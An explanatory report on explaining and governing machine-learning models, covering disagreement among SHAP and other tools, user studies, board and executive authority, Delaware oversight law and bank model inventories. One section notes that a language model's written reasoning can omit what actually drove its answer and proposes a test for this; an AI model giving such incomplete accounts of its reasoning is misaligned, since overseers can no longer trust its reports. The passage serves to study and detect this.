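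The researchers then applied six tools to models trained on four datasets, covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. One measure was the share of top-ranked inputs that two tools had in common. If each tool lists five inputs and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. The tools disagreed more about loan applicants, who were described by twenty inputs, than about defendants, who were described by seven. On news articles, most pairs of tools gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On images, SHAP agreed closely with LIME, a tool that fits a simple linear model around a single case, but several other pairs hardly agreed.

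In one study, about 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite tool, or did not know what to do.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that settling on one tool is not enough. Hwang, Lee and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same trained model and the same cases. For one refused loan applicant, the top factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another, even though the prediction had not changed. They found such instability across four datasets and several types of model, even when the model's prediction was highly confident.

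The difference comes partly from the sample of other cases that SHAP uses to fill in missing facts. Hwang and colleagues used 100 cases, a common number in the software's tutorials. They cite earlier work in which using 1,000 made explanations more stable but took more computing. Their experiments used the general-purpose versions of SHAP, so the lender should check which version its data scientists run before assuming that its explanations are equally unstable. The lender can also run the explanation five times and discard any reason that appears only once.

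The choice of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used 24 datasets to compare pairs of models that made identical predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models ranked the inputs substantially differently, with a rank correlation below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Models of the same type usually agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones.

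In the lender's example, a tree-based model can represent the extra 5 points of risk that arise when low income and missed payments occur together. A linear model has no term for the combination, so it has to spread that risk over the separate inputs. The explanation of each model may be accurate. But if an equally good model would have put income first, the lender should be careful about telling a refused applicant that missed payments are the main reason they are a bad risk. It can truthfully say only that missed payments weighed most in the model it chose.

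### How people use explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organizations, which mostly used explanations internally. The most common users were the engineers who had built the models, who used explanations to look for faults. Shapley values were the most common kind of explanation. One organization supplied them to financial institutions, where risk analysts checked before launch that a credit model used the same factors a person would. Loan officers could see the explanations, but borrowers could not. Many interviewees worked for members of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies good practice, so their organizations may have been more interested in the subject than most companies.

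Many organizations judged an explanation by whether it matched what their experts already believed. The organization that supplied the credit explanations found LIME's results counterintuitive and considered it worse than Shapley values. That judgment may have been right, since LIME can be unstable. But a surprising explanation can also mean that the model is behaving strangely, and a company that keeps only tools whose results match its experts' beliefs will have trouble detecting this.

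Data scientists can also misread the tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and an explanation tool. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, such as changing the age of some high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. The participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and concluded that this made sense, despite being unable to say why.

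In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score meant on a chart explaining a single prediction. Some participants saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but considered it just as ready for use.

Kaur and colleagues also compared SHAP with a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. People read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort. The model was also about as accurate as the gradient-boosted model in the SHAP condition (90.7% versus 90.4%), which supports Rudin's view of tabular data. People using either tool still overlooked problems.

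Seeing how a model works does not always help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw how the model calculated its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. For ordinary apartments, all the versions gave the same predictions.

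People who saw the two-fact calculation were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-fact version. Participants were also shown an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see this calculation corrected the price less than people who could not.

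The likely reason was too much information. When the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown the transparent version then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The lender could likewise flag applications unlike those in the training data and ask loan officers to record a judgment before they see the score.

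These user studies date from 2018 to 2020, and people may have become better at reading the charts since then. Members of the public pricing apartments also differ from loan officers who see similar cases every day. Even so, a company should count an explanation as a safeguard only after watching its own staff use it on cases with known errors.

### Reasoning that language models write out

Shapley values are hard to use with the lender's complaints model because each letter contains hundreds of words that depend on one another. Staff are more likely to rely on the reasoning the model writes before its answer. This reasoning reads like a colleague's notes, but it may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

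Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* distinguishes two reasons a model may write out its reasoning. On some difficult problems, the model cannot reach the answer without writing out the steps, so the text is part of the calculation. On easier problems, it may write an explanation only because it learned to in training, and this habit is less stable. Most complaints are probably easy enough to fall into the second group.

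Anthropic's tests of its Claude models showed that a model's written output can leave out something important, but they did not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

The lender can test the written reasoning without access to the model's internals. It could take 200 past complaints and submit each one twice, the second time with an added line saying that the customer has 50,000 in savings. If the refund decision changes in 30 cases and the written reasoning mentions the savings in only 6 of them, the savings may have affected up to 24 decisions without appearing in the reasoning. Some decisions would have changed anyway, because language models can answer the same text differently each time. The lender should also submit the original complaints twice and count how many decisions change by chance.

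A good result would show only that this influence appears in the reasoning. The lender would have to repeat the test for other influences that matter, such as a foreign name or a threat to call a lawyer.

Some researchers are trying to build language models that are interpretable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that gives every model it produces the same library of concepts and the same way of adding up their contributions. Separate training runs still produce different models, but people can explain them all in the same terms. The lender would have to choose a model of this kind to benefit, because it cannot add the library to a finished model it rents from a provider.

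### Criteria for choosing

For decisions with serious effects on people, a company should first build the best interpretable model it can and compare its accuracy with that of the opaque model. If the difference is small, the interpretable model is the better choice, because staff can check its rules and give applicants the actual reasons for a decision. If the difference is large, the company should work out whom the extra mistakes would affect and how seriously, since an additional 2,000 errors a year might mean creditworthy people being refused mortgages or only slightly worse timing for marketing emails.

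There are also options in between. For example, the lender's data scientists can constrain the boosted model so that another missed payment never improves a score. This guarantees one property that managers care about, which no explanation tool can do, although it does not make the whole model readable.

Evidence of a model's performance is most useful when the company finds out quickly, and for every kind of case, whether the model was right. A staff canteen can check its demand forecast every afternoon, so it has little need for an explanation of how the model works. A lender may wait years to see whether a loan is repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The lender's accuracy figures are therefore a weaker basis for relying on an opaque model, even though it has far more data than the canteen.

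Explanation tools are best for finding things to investigate. If SHAP ranks postal codes among the most influential inputs, a data scientist can remove them, retrain the model and see what changes. Before the lender gives any such explanation to a customer, it should check that the main reasons stay the same across repeated runs and that changing the inputs they cite changes the score.

The lender has fewer options for its complaints model. It could not generate the replies with a short list of rules, and the provider controls the model's internals. The lender has to judge the model by checking samples of its replies against the facts of each complaint. It can also rely less on the model by using it to draft the letters while staff decide on refunds under a written policy.

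## Dividing decisions between the board, executives and technical teams

If the lender lets a language model draft letters while staff decide on refunds, someone has to choose that arrangement, set its limits and change it when it goes wrong. The board has formal authority over all of this and delegates some of it to executives and technical teams. But when a board approves a scoring model it cannot evaluate, it leaves most of the decision to the people who built the model.

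### How control moves to the people with the information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over a decision "real authority". Its economic model has two parties, which at the lender could be the executives and the data science team. They can carry out one of several projects, such as different versions of the scoring model, or none. At first, neither party knows what any project would yield. Each then either finds out or learns nothing. The executives find out with probability E and the team with probability e, and each can raise its own probability by making more effort.

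Executives who find out choose the project they like best, whatever the team proposes. If only the team finds out, it proposes its own favorite. The executives could refuse, but they cannot tell which alternative is better, and some alternatives would be disastrous. As long as the two sides' interests overlap enough, the executives do best to approve the proposal. The team therefore decides in effect with probability

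(1 − E) × e

If e is 0.9 and E is 0.1, the result is 0.81, so the team makes the choice about four times out of five even though the executives have kept all the formal authority. If the executives raise E to 0.5 and the team stays as well informed as before, the result falls to 0.45.

Being informed here means knowing what each project would yield, which does not require knowing how the project works inside. The lender's executives can be well informed about a scoring model that nobody can explain if they know how many good borrowers it would reject, how many bad loans it would approve and which customers its mistakes would harm. A data scientist who has studied hundreds of the model's decision trees but never tested it on self-employed applicants may be less well informed.

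Executives who know very little still have some power. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would cause a loss, and the team can prove which ones, the executives can refuse to approve anything until the team has ruled those projects out. This only works with what they call hard information, meaning evidence that the executives can verify, such as test results that a second team can reproduce rather than a data scientist's assurance that the model is fine.

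Real authority also moves downward when executives are short of time. An executive responsible for too many activities has little time to learn about each one, and so approves many proposals that subordinates have in effect chosen. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. The lender's board would be in the same position if it received 60 pages about a scoring model three days before the launch.

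The theory assumes, too optimistically, that a team that has learned nothing will admit this and recommend doing nothing. A team with a launch date may recommend its model anyway, and an opaque model makes it easier for the team to overestimate what it knows.

### When closer supervision backfires

The obvious remedy is for executives to learn more, but this can make the team learn less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the team chooses its effort so that

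(1 − E) × b = g′(e)

Here b is the benefit the team gets when its favorite project goes ahead, and g′(e) is the extra work it takes to become slightly better informed. When E rises, the executives are more likely to overrule the team, so the left side shrinks and the team puts in less work.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the executives' favorite project is worth 100 to them and the team's favorite is worth 80 to them on average. Before subtracting the cost of their own effort, the executives can expect

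(E × 100) + ((1 − E) × e × 80)

With E at 0.1 and e at 0.9, executives get 74.8. If they raise E to 0.5 and the team keeps working as hard, they get 86. But if the team reacts by letting e fall to 0.5, the executives get only 70, despite spending more of their own time. Executives who knew nearly everything would do well even with an idle team, but few have time to learn that much about a scoring model.

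Supervision can also discourage people from sharing what they know. In the model, a well-informed team gains little from briefing executives who might then overrule it, unless the two sides want nearly the same thing. This risk disappears if the team has the right to make the decision itself. An executive who wants to hear about a machine learning system's weaknesses may therefore get more candid answers by promising to leave the choice of algorithm to the data scientists.

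Closer checking has the opposite effect when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong. Aghion and Tirole point out that it makes people behave better in cases such as embezzlement or tax evasion. The lender can therefore check every release for banned inputs and skipped tests with little risk to the team's initiative, but it should be more careful about having executives redo the team's design choices.

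Aghion and Tirole's argument is theoretical. They illustrate it with business history and casual observation, and say that only more thorough studies could settle whether its predictions are realistic. Their basic model also assumes that the team does not respond to pay. The model gives a reason to ask how a new layer of approval will affect the people below it, but not a way to calculate how much oversight a data science team will tolerate.

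### Decisions to keep and decisions to delegate

Aghion and Tirole also offer a rule for dividing decisions to keep both sides willing to work together. Executives should keep a decision when B(1 − α), their loss if the team's favorite goes ahead instead of their own, is large compared with b(1 − β), the team's loss in the opposite case. Executives should therefore keep decisions that matter a great deal to them and on which the team's preferences differ from theirs, and delegate those on which they can trust the team or have little at stake.

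This suggests that the board and executives should keep four decisions about a machine learning model: what it is for, how much error is acceptable, who may be harmed, and who has the authority to stop it. Data scientists can advise on all four, but a mistake would affect customers and the whole company, and a team that wants its model to go live has an interest in the outcome.

Deciding how much error to accept is mostly a matter of values and money, although it looks technical. Suppose the lender's data scientists compare two cut-offs for the score. With the looser cut-off, the lender would refuse 60 people who would have repaid and accept 20 who would default, out of every 1,000 applicants. With the stricter one, it would refuse 90 and accept 12. Over 200,000 applications a year, the stricter cut-off would prevent 1,600 defaults and turn away another 6,000 good borrowers. If a default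 costs 5,000 and a good loan earns 800, the lender would save 8 million and give up 4.8 million.

The stricter cut-off raises estimated profit by 3.2 million. Executives and the board should decide whether that justifies refusing 6,000 more people who would have repaid, and they can do so without understanding how the model's decision trees work. They should also ask who the 6,000 are. If a third of them are self-employed, the lender is close to having a policy on self-employed borrowers, even if nobody intended one. The lender never sees how refused applicants would have behaved, so the estimates are uncertain and the data scientists should give a range.

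Executives can delegate other decisions about a model more safely if they keep the authority to stop it. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a team can start work without permission, and its superior later evaluates the results and can stop the project. Because reversing a project is costly, the superior does so only when the stakes exceed that cost. The lender can lower the cost by keeping its previous scoring model ready to run. Without a fallback, stopping the model means stopping lending, so executives will be slow to do it. The decision can also involve much more than one model, as it did at Zillow, which closed its home-buying business in 2021.

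The table shows one way the lender could divide its decisions.

| Decision | Who decides | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to score loan applications with a model, and which other uses to forbid | Board | How lending would work without the model; what could go wrong if someone reused the score |
| The balance between refused good borrowers and accepted bad loans | Executives, within the board's limit on losses | Estimated results for several cut-offs |
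| How much worse the model may perform for any group of customers | Board | Error rates by group; legal advice |
| Whether the complaints model may decide refunds or only draft letters | Executives | Errors in a sample of replies; what a wrong refusal costs a customer |
| Whether a new version goes live | A committee of executives, after independent reviewers have challenged the evidence | Test results, known weaknesses and the reviewers' objections |
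| Type of algorithm, number of trees and other settings | Data scientists | Results on data kept out of training |
| Which inputs to use | Data scientists, from a list that compliance staff have approved | What each input measures and what it might stand in for |
| Wording of the complaints model's standing instructions | The product manager for complaints | Sample replies before and after the change |
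| Suspending a model | The manager on duty | Signs of trouble agreed in advance; how to switch to the fallback |
| Restarting a suspended model | Executives, who inform the board | What went wrong and evidence that the repair works |

The authority to suspend a model is held at a lower level of the company than the authority to restart it. If a manager suspends the lender's scoring model unnecessarily, some decisions are slow for a day, but if the manager has to find an executive first, several hundred bad decisions may go through. Restarting is rarely as urgent, and the people who built the model will usually want to restart it too soon.

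The split also depends on what the executives already know. In Aghion and Tirole's account, superiors should keep decisions on subjects they know very well from experience, because the team's initiative adds less there. A head of lending with 20 years in small-business loans may be right to set the cut-off for those loans and leave the car-loan cut-off to someone else.

### Product managers and company divisions

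A decision table records formal authority. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence of what happens in practice. It reports interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product management roles, both about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Earlier research had described product managers as gatekeepers, because engineers and ethics specialists had to persuade them before anything changed. The product managers instead described their role as upholding standards set by more senior people, which the paper compares to a guardrail.

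If both accounts are right, a decision can go unmade at every level. An engineer might take a concern to the product manager, who assumes that another department has dealt with it. One interviewee, "Peter", described "trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Another said that promotions depended on shipping products. In the survey, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a problem for them or their team.

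Respondents mostly took precautions they could take alone. About 47% had considered data privacy and taken steps to protect it, but only 25% had audited generative AI tools, and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. All these practices were more common where respondents reported committed leaders, written principles or a policy on generative AI.

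Smith and colleagues describe the largest figure, an odds ratio of 14.44 between having a policy and doing adversarial testing, as an increase in likelihood, but it compares odds, not probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 43% of people with a policy did, which is between eight and nine times the share. The survey also cannot show that policies caused the testing, since a company that takes AI seriously may have both. Only about half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, and a quarter worked in product marketing.

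The study still suggests a practical check. The lender could separately ask the compliance team, the head of customer service and the product manager for complaints who would decide to withdraw the model if its replies began to mislead customers. Three different answers would show that the decision table is not being followed in practice.

Evidence on decentralized companies is thinner, and little of it concerns machine learning. Aghion and Tirole cite the historian Alfred Chandler's account of how Du Pont, General Motors and Standard Oil moved decisions to lower levels after they had grown. They observe that companies usually let divisions run manufacturing and purchasing but keep central control of long-term investment and company-wide matters such as advertising and union bargaining. Smith and colleagues cite a 2022 study of German start-ups in which ethical practices took hold when people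 treated them as both an individual and a shared responsibility, helped by Germany's tradition of group decision-making. Neither example shows how a large company with independent divisions should run its models.

A division's model can still harm the whole company. If the lender owned a car-finance business that built its own scoring model, customers and regulators would probably blame the lender for unfair refusals. The lender could let the division choose its algorithm and cut-off, but set the limit on error rates by group for every division and keep the power to suspend any division's model. This works only if the head office knows about the models, and the practitioners' accounts of "shadow IT" show that it sometimes does not.

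### How many directors know about AI

Published figures on directors' knowledge of AI vary widely. The Conference Board's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026) reports that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise by the end of 2025. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) puts the share at 5%. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), using data from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), finds that about a fifth of non-executive directors at S&P 500 companies have AI skills.

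Most of the gap probably comes from what each organization counts. EY counts directors whose AI experience the company mentions in its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they vote. Morgan Stanley relies on ISS to identify skills, and ISS appears to use a broad definition. Of the directors ISS lists as having AI skills, 62% joined their boards in 2022 or earlier. Morgan Stanley concludes that these directors are unlikely to have been executives while a company was adopting AI.

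A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. *Enhancing AI Governance*, by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, counted only directors with professional or academic experience directly relevant to AI. They made up 2% of 14,528 directors at 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed markets.

Some of the remaining difference comes from timing, since The Conference Board's data end in December 2025, while EY's run to July 29, 2026 and include a new season of proxy statements. The Conference Board's release also calls its figure a share of directors in some places and a share of companies in others. Only a share of directors is consistent with the other counts.

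The percentage of companies with an expert on the board is higher than the percentage of directors who are experts. If 37 of 100 ten-member boards had one expert each, 37% of companies would have an expert, but only 3.7% of directors would be experts. By EY's count, 37% of S&P 500 companies cite AI experience for at least one director. In the ISS data used by Morgan Stanley, the figure is 68%. InvestorDaily's *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability* reports another ISS count, in which 69% of S&P 500 companies had no director with clearly disclosed AI skills. A company could be included or excluded depending on whether a career in software counts as AI experience.

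Estimates of board oversight of AI differ mainly because they cover companies of different sizes. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 American companies (8%) disclosed that the board oversees AI. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* cites a review by the investor adviser Glass Lewis, which found that 54% of the S&P 100, a group of the largest companies, disclosed this in their 2025 proxy statements. If both used the same definition, 54 of the 245 companies would be in the S&P 100, and the rate among the other companies in ISS's sample would be about 6%.

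| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tufford and colleagues | Directors with directly relevant AI experience, developed markets, December 2021 to June 2025 | 2% |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise, December 2025 | 2.7% |
| EY | S&P 500 directors with AI experience cited in the proxy statement, July 2026 | 5% |
| Morgan Stanley | S&P 500 non-executives with AI skills according to ISS, June 2026 | About 20% |
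| ISS | 3,048 US companies disclosing board oversight of AI, January 2026 | 8% |
| Wenger | S&P 100 companies disclosing board oversight of AI, 2025 | 54% |

These figures count disclosures and biographies. A board can discuss its models every month without telling shareholders, or disclose a committee that rarely discusses them. When the Conference Board surveyed 130 executives, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI and 25% said it had little or no fluency. This is a more direct measure of boards' understanding, though executives may not be the best judges of the people who supervise them.

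An AI expert on the board is also of limited use without a role in the board's work. Tufford and colleagues checked whether directors with AI expertise were independent, had a financial stake in the company's long-term success, sat on few enough boards to have time, and held a position such as a committee seat. By mid-2025, 25% of the boards had an AI expert, but only 14% had one who met all four criteria. Experts who fell short most often lacked a meaningful position on the board.

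Tufford and colleagues also warn that other directors may defer to the expert instead of looking into matters themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority would then pass from the technical team to one director, and the rest of the board would be as uninformed as before. In a foreword to the paper, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors mentions two alternatives: teaching the whole board enough to discuss AI, or having an independent expert report to it regularly. The lender's directors could start with the cut-off example, since anyone who can choose between those two cut-offs understands one of the most important decisions about the model.

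Companies assign board oversight of AI to different committees. EY found a technology committee on 17% of S&P 500 boards and reports that most companies have given the subject to an existing committee, usually audit. Wenger describes three arrangements. Meta assigned AI to its privacy and product compliance committee, Citigroup assigned it to its technology committee, and Lockheed Martin's full board kept the main responsibility while three committees took parts of it. Splitting the work among committees suits a company with very different kinds of AI, but it increases the chance that each committee will assume another is overseeing the technology.

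### Directors' and officers' legal duties

American law on these duties comes largely from Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. Under a doctrine named after the Caremark case, directors can be liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for reporting risks to the board, or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it or to act on its warnings, known as red flags.

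Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* explains that Delaware allows a company to adopt a charter clause that removes directors' liability for breaches of the duty of care. At a company with such a clause, shareholders who sue directors over poor oversight must show bad faith rather than mere carelessness. Because they sue on the company's behalf, they normally have to ask the board to bring the case first, unless they can show that most of the directors face a substantial risk of liability themselves.

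In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak linked to an ice cream company, Delaware's Supreme Court made clear that boards must pay particular attention to risks that are central to the business. Matera applies this to AI in *Algorithmic Oversight*. Directors should know where AI systems affect the company's main risks and why that matters, but they do not have to master machine learning. The lender's scoring model is almost certainly central because it decides who gets a loan, while the canteen's demand forecast is not.

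Boeing's two cases show the difference between a weak claim and a strong one. After 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the directors, and the court let the case proceed. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports. Boeing settled, created a safety committee and put safety on the agenda of every board meeting. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug came off another 737 MAX in flight. Workers had removed its four bolts for a repair and never put them back.

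Shareholders sued again, with 95 pages of warnings that they said the board had ignored. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in August 2026. Wachtell Lipton's *Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns on Bad Faith* (2026) summarizes the principle as requiring boards to make a good-faith effort, not to be infallible. The court treated the regular reports of safety problems as evidence that the reporting system was working, and it deferred to the board's judgment about how to respond.

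Yim, Cohen and colleagues set out the court's test for a red flag in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. The warning must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The directors must have seen it, and it must concern misconduct similar to whatever caused the later harm. It must also go beyond the routine business risks that boards handle.

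They contrast the decision with *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a case about Regions Bank. The court found it reasonable to infer bad faith because the board took a year and a half to end an illegal practice, apparently to gain time to replace the revenue. The court also accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did so alone.

At the lender, a quarterly report showing that the scoring model is right for only 74% of self-employed applicants would probably count as a report on a continuing risk, particularly if someone was working on the problem. But if the directors read a memo in which the compliance team warned that the model uses an input the law forbids, and they kept the model for another year because replacing it would reduce lending, their position would look much more like the one at Regions Bank.

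In the McDonald's case, the court extended the duty of oversight to officers, within the areas for which they are responsible, though Matera says this extension remains debated. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a case in which officers were accused of failing to report drug-safety compliance problems to the board. The court allowed the claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer to proceed but dismissed those against the chief financial officer, whose core responsibilities did not include drug-safety compliance. A decision table like the lender's, which makes the head of lending responsible for the scoring model, may therefore also settle who had a legal duty to report the model's faults.

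Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and suitable experts. Matera argues that this reliance must be informed and that directors should reconsider it from time to time. A board that accepted a vendor's assurances in 2024 and never asked about the model again would have a weak claim to the statute's protection, especially after complaints began to rise.

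Australian law can be stricter on directors who leave matters to others. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), known as the Centro case, the Federal Court of Australia found that directors of the Centro property group had breached their duty of care by approving accounts with serious errors, including about 1.5 billion Australian dollars of debt classed as long-term although it was due within a year. Management and the outside auditors had missed the mistake. The court held that directors could take advice but had to read the accounts themselves, understand them and apply what they already knew about the company's debts.

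A director in Delaware who carelessly approved a misleading report might face no damages if the company's charter had the usual clause limiting directors' liability. In the Centro case, the directors breached their duty by being careless. That judgment concerned financial accounts, which Australian law requires directors to approve, and it does not imply that they must understand a gradient-boosted model in the same way. The nearest equivalent to the accounts would be a short report on the model's purpose, errors and effects on customers. A director who had heard for months about angry self-employed customers, and approved a report that did not mention them, would be in a similar position to the Centro directors.

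### Court rulings on the oversight of AI

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, by May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim based on a failure to oversee AI risk. In Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, lawyers at the firm Akerman also write that no Delaware court has issued a final decision on such a claim. The August ruling on Boeing concerned manufacturing, so it did not change this.

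In an earlier Delaware case, a telecommunications company's shareholder sued, alleging that the company had failed to stop its parent from centralizing customer data to train AI. Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile* (2024) reports that the judge dismissed the complaint because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would have been pointless. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how well a board must supervise a model.

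Shareholders have since brought suits elsewhere. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a California federal suit claiming that Apple's directors and executives knowingly used copyrighted material to develop AI services. In Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the plaintiffs allege that the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, ignored warnings about unlawful training data and misleading public statements. Both reports cover new lawsuits, so these are allegations that a court may not accept. The suits also concern how the companies obtained data to build AI, which has little to do with whether anyone could explain the resulting models.

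Investors have had more success with claims about what companies disclose. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that a New York federal judge allowed investors to continue with part of a case claiming that CVS Health misrepresented the effects of its use of AI. A company that exaggerates how carefully it supervises its models could face a similar claim, even if the supervision itself would satisfy a Delaware court.

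### Whether a sound process is enough

Matera says courts will look at process rather than evaluate algorithms. Judges ask whether directors made a genuine effort to supervise the systems they relied on, with someone clearly in charge, regular reports, periodic reviews and a way to raise problems. Debevoise draws a similar lesson from the Boeing dismissal and advises boards to record the diagnosis of each risk, who is responsible for it and how the company responded.

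There are good reasons for this approach besides avoiding lawsuits. Directors cannot check a model's reasoning if its developers cannot, but they can check whether someone tested the model and how the company responded to objections. Records also let later readers find out who knew what. A rule that judged directors by outcomes would punish boards for errors that no reasonable effort could have prevented, which might lead them to avoid useful models.

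Erpenbach argues that a company can follow every step of its process and still lose control, because a model's role can change after approval. People may start to defer to a tool that was supposed to support their decisions, until their sign-off is a formality. A provider's routine update may change how a model behaves, while the company's files still refer to the original approval. She therefore proposes a periodic "functional continuity review" to check that the model still influences the same decision, with the same risks, as when the company approved it. Major updates, changes of provider and new connections to other software would be reasons to reopen the approval.

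In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera describes warnings that the monitoring itself has failed. Suppose a lender uses a model to pick out serious complaints for the board, and the number it picks out falls by half. Service may have improved, or the model may have started missing serious complaints. If complaints to the regulator rise over the same months, the second explanation is more likely, and directors who do nothing could find it harder to show good faith.

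The Boeing case is good evidence that a process can satisfy a court without controlling the risk. The board's 2022 and 2023 compliance reports described continuing failures in "stamping", the procedure for certifying completed manufacturing steps and recording when parts are removed and replaced. In 2024 the door plug came off after workers had removed its bolts without recording it. The directors had still met their legal duty. The court found that the company had been very attentive to the stamping problem, although its efforts had not produced meaningful improvement.

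A company that cares about more than liability should therefore accept Erpenbach's addition, even though she offers arguments for it but no data on how well it works. The lender could do this at little cost by counting how often loan officers depart from the scoring model's recommendation. If they did so in 12% of cases in the first year and 1% in the third, the model may be making decisions that the board believed people were making. Alternatively, the model may have improved, or the officers may have learned when to trust it. To find out, the lender could slip 50 past applications with known scoring errors into the officers' work and see how many they catch.

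## Listing models, ranking them by risk and having them independently challenged

A lender can check whether its loan officers are deferring to a model only if someone has recorded that the model exists and how the officers are supposed to use it. Banks have kept such records for longer than most companies. They list their models, rank them by the harm an error could do, and have people who did not build a model examine it. These reviewers spend the most effort on the highest-risk models.

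The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this method in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes the guidance as a response to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that had too little independent challenge and underestimated how far investments could fall together. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

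### What belongs on the list

The list, called a model inventory, usually covers models under development as well as those in use. The company first has to decide what counts as a model. SR 26-2 limits the term to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as most spreadsheets, and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that the complexity requirement is new, so banks may be able to remove some tools from their inventories.

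The lender's scoring model qualifies under this definition, and a handwritten rule that refuses anyone with three missed payments does not. A list of three rules that an algorithm learned from past loans is harder to classify, because a statistical method produced it but it is hardly complex. If the lender replaced its scoring model with such a list, it might leave the system that decides every loan off its inventory because that system was easy to read. A company that is free to choose its own definition should list anything whose output regularly affects a decision, and use the ranking to separate the important from the trivial.

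Each entry should tell a stranger what the model is for and whom to call about it. British guidance asks banks to record when someone last validated a model and when the next validation is due, as Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes further details that a bank may record. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI. The details include what a system is not designed to do, which data it may use, what actions it could take and when a person should review or suspend it. The lender's entry for its complaints model might look like this:

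| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The product manager for complaints, by name |
| Approved use | Drafting replies for staff to check |
| Forbidden uses | Deciding refunds; ranking complaints by seriousness |
| Source | The provider's name, the model version and the date it last changed |
| Data it can read | The complaint and the customer's payment history |
| Actions it can take alone | None; a member of staff sends every letter |
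| Connected systems | Customer database; the monthly complaints report to executives |
| Rank | Medium, with the reason |
| Reviews | Date of the last one, date of the next, objections still open |
| Fallback | Staff write replies from templates |

### Models that escape the list

Some models are built into other products. An article published by the trade body UK Finance gives customer segmentation and fraud prevention software as examples, and warns that a bank may have thousands of models besides the well-known ones. Other tools are missed from the list because employees use them without permission. The American Banker article mentions browser extensions, personal accounts on company devices and consumer tools that run outside the company's network. It argues that a ban on such tools is only an instruction until the company can show that people follow it.

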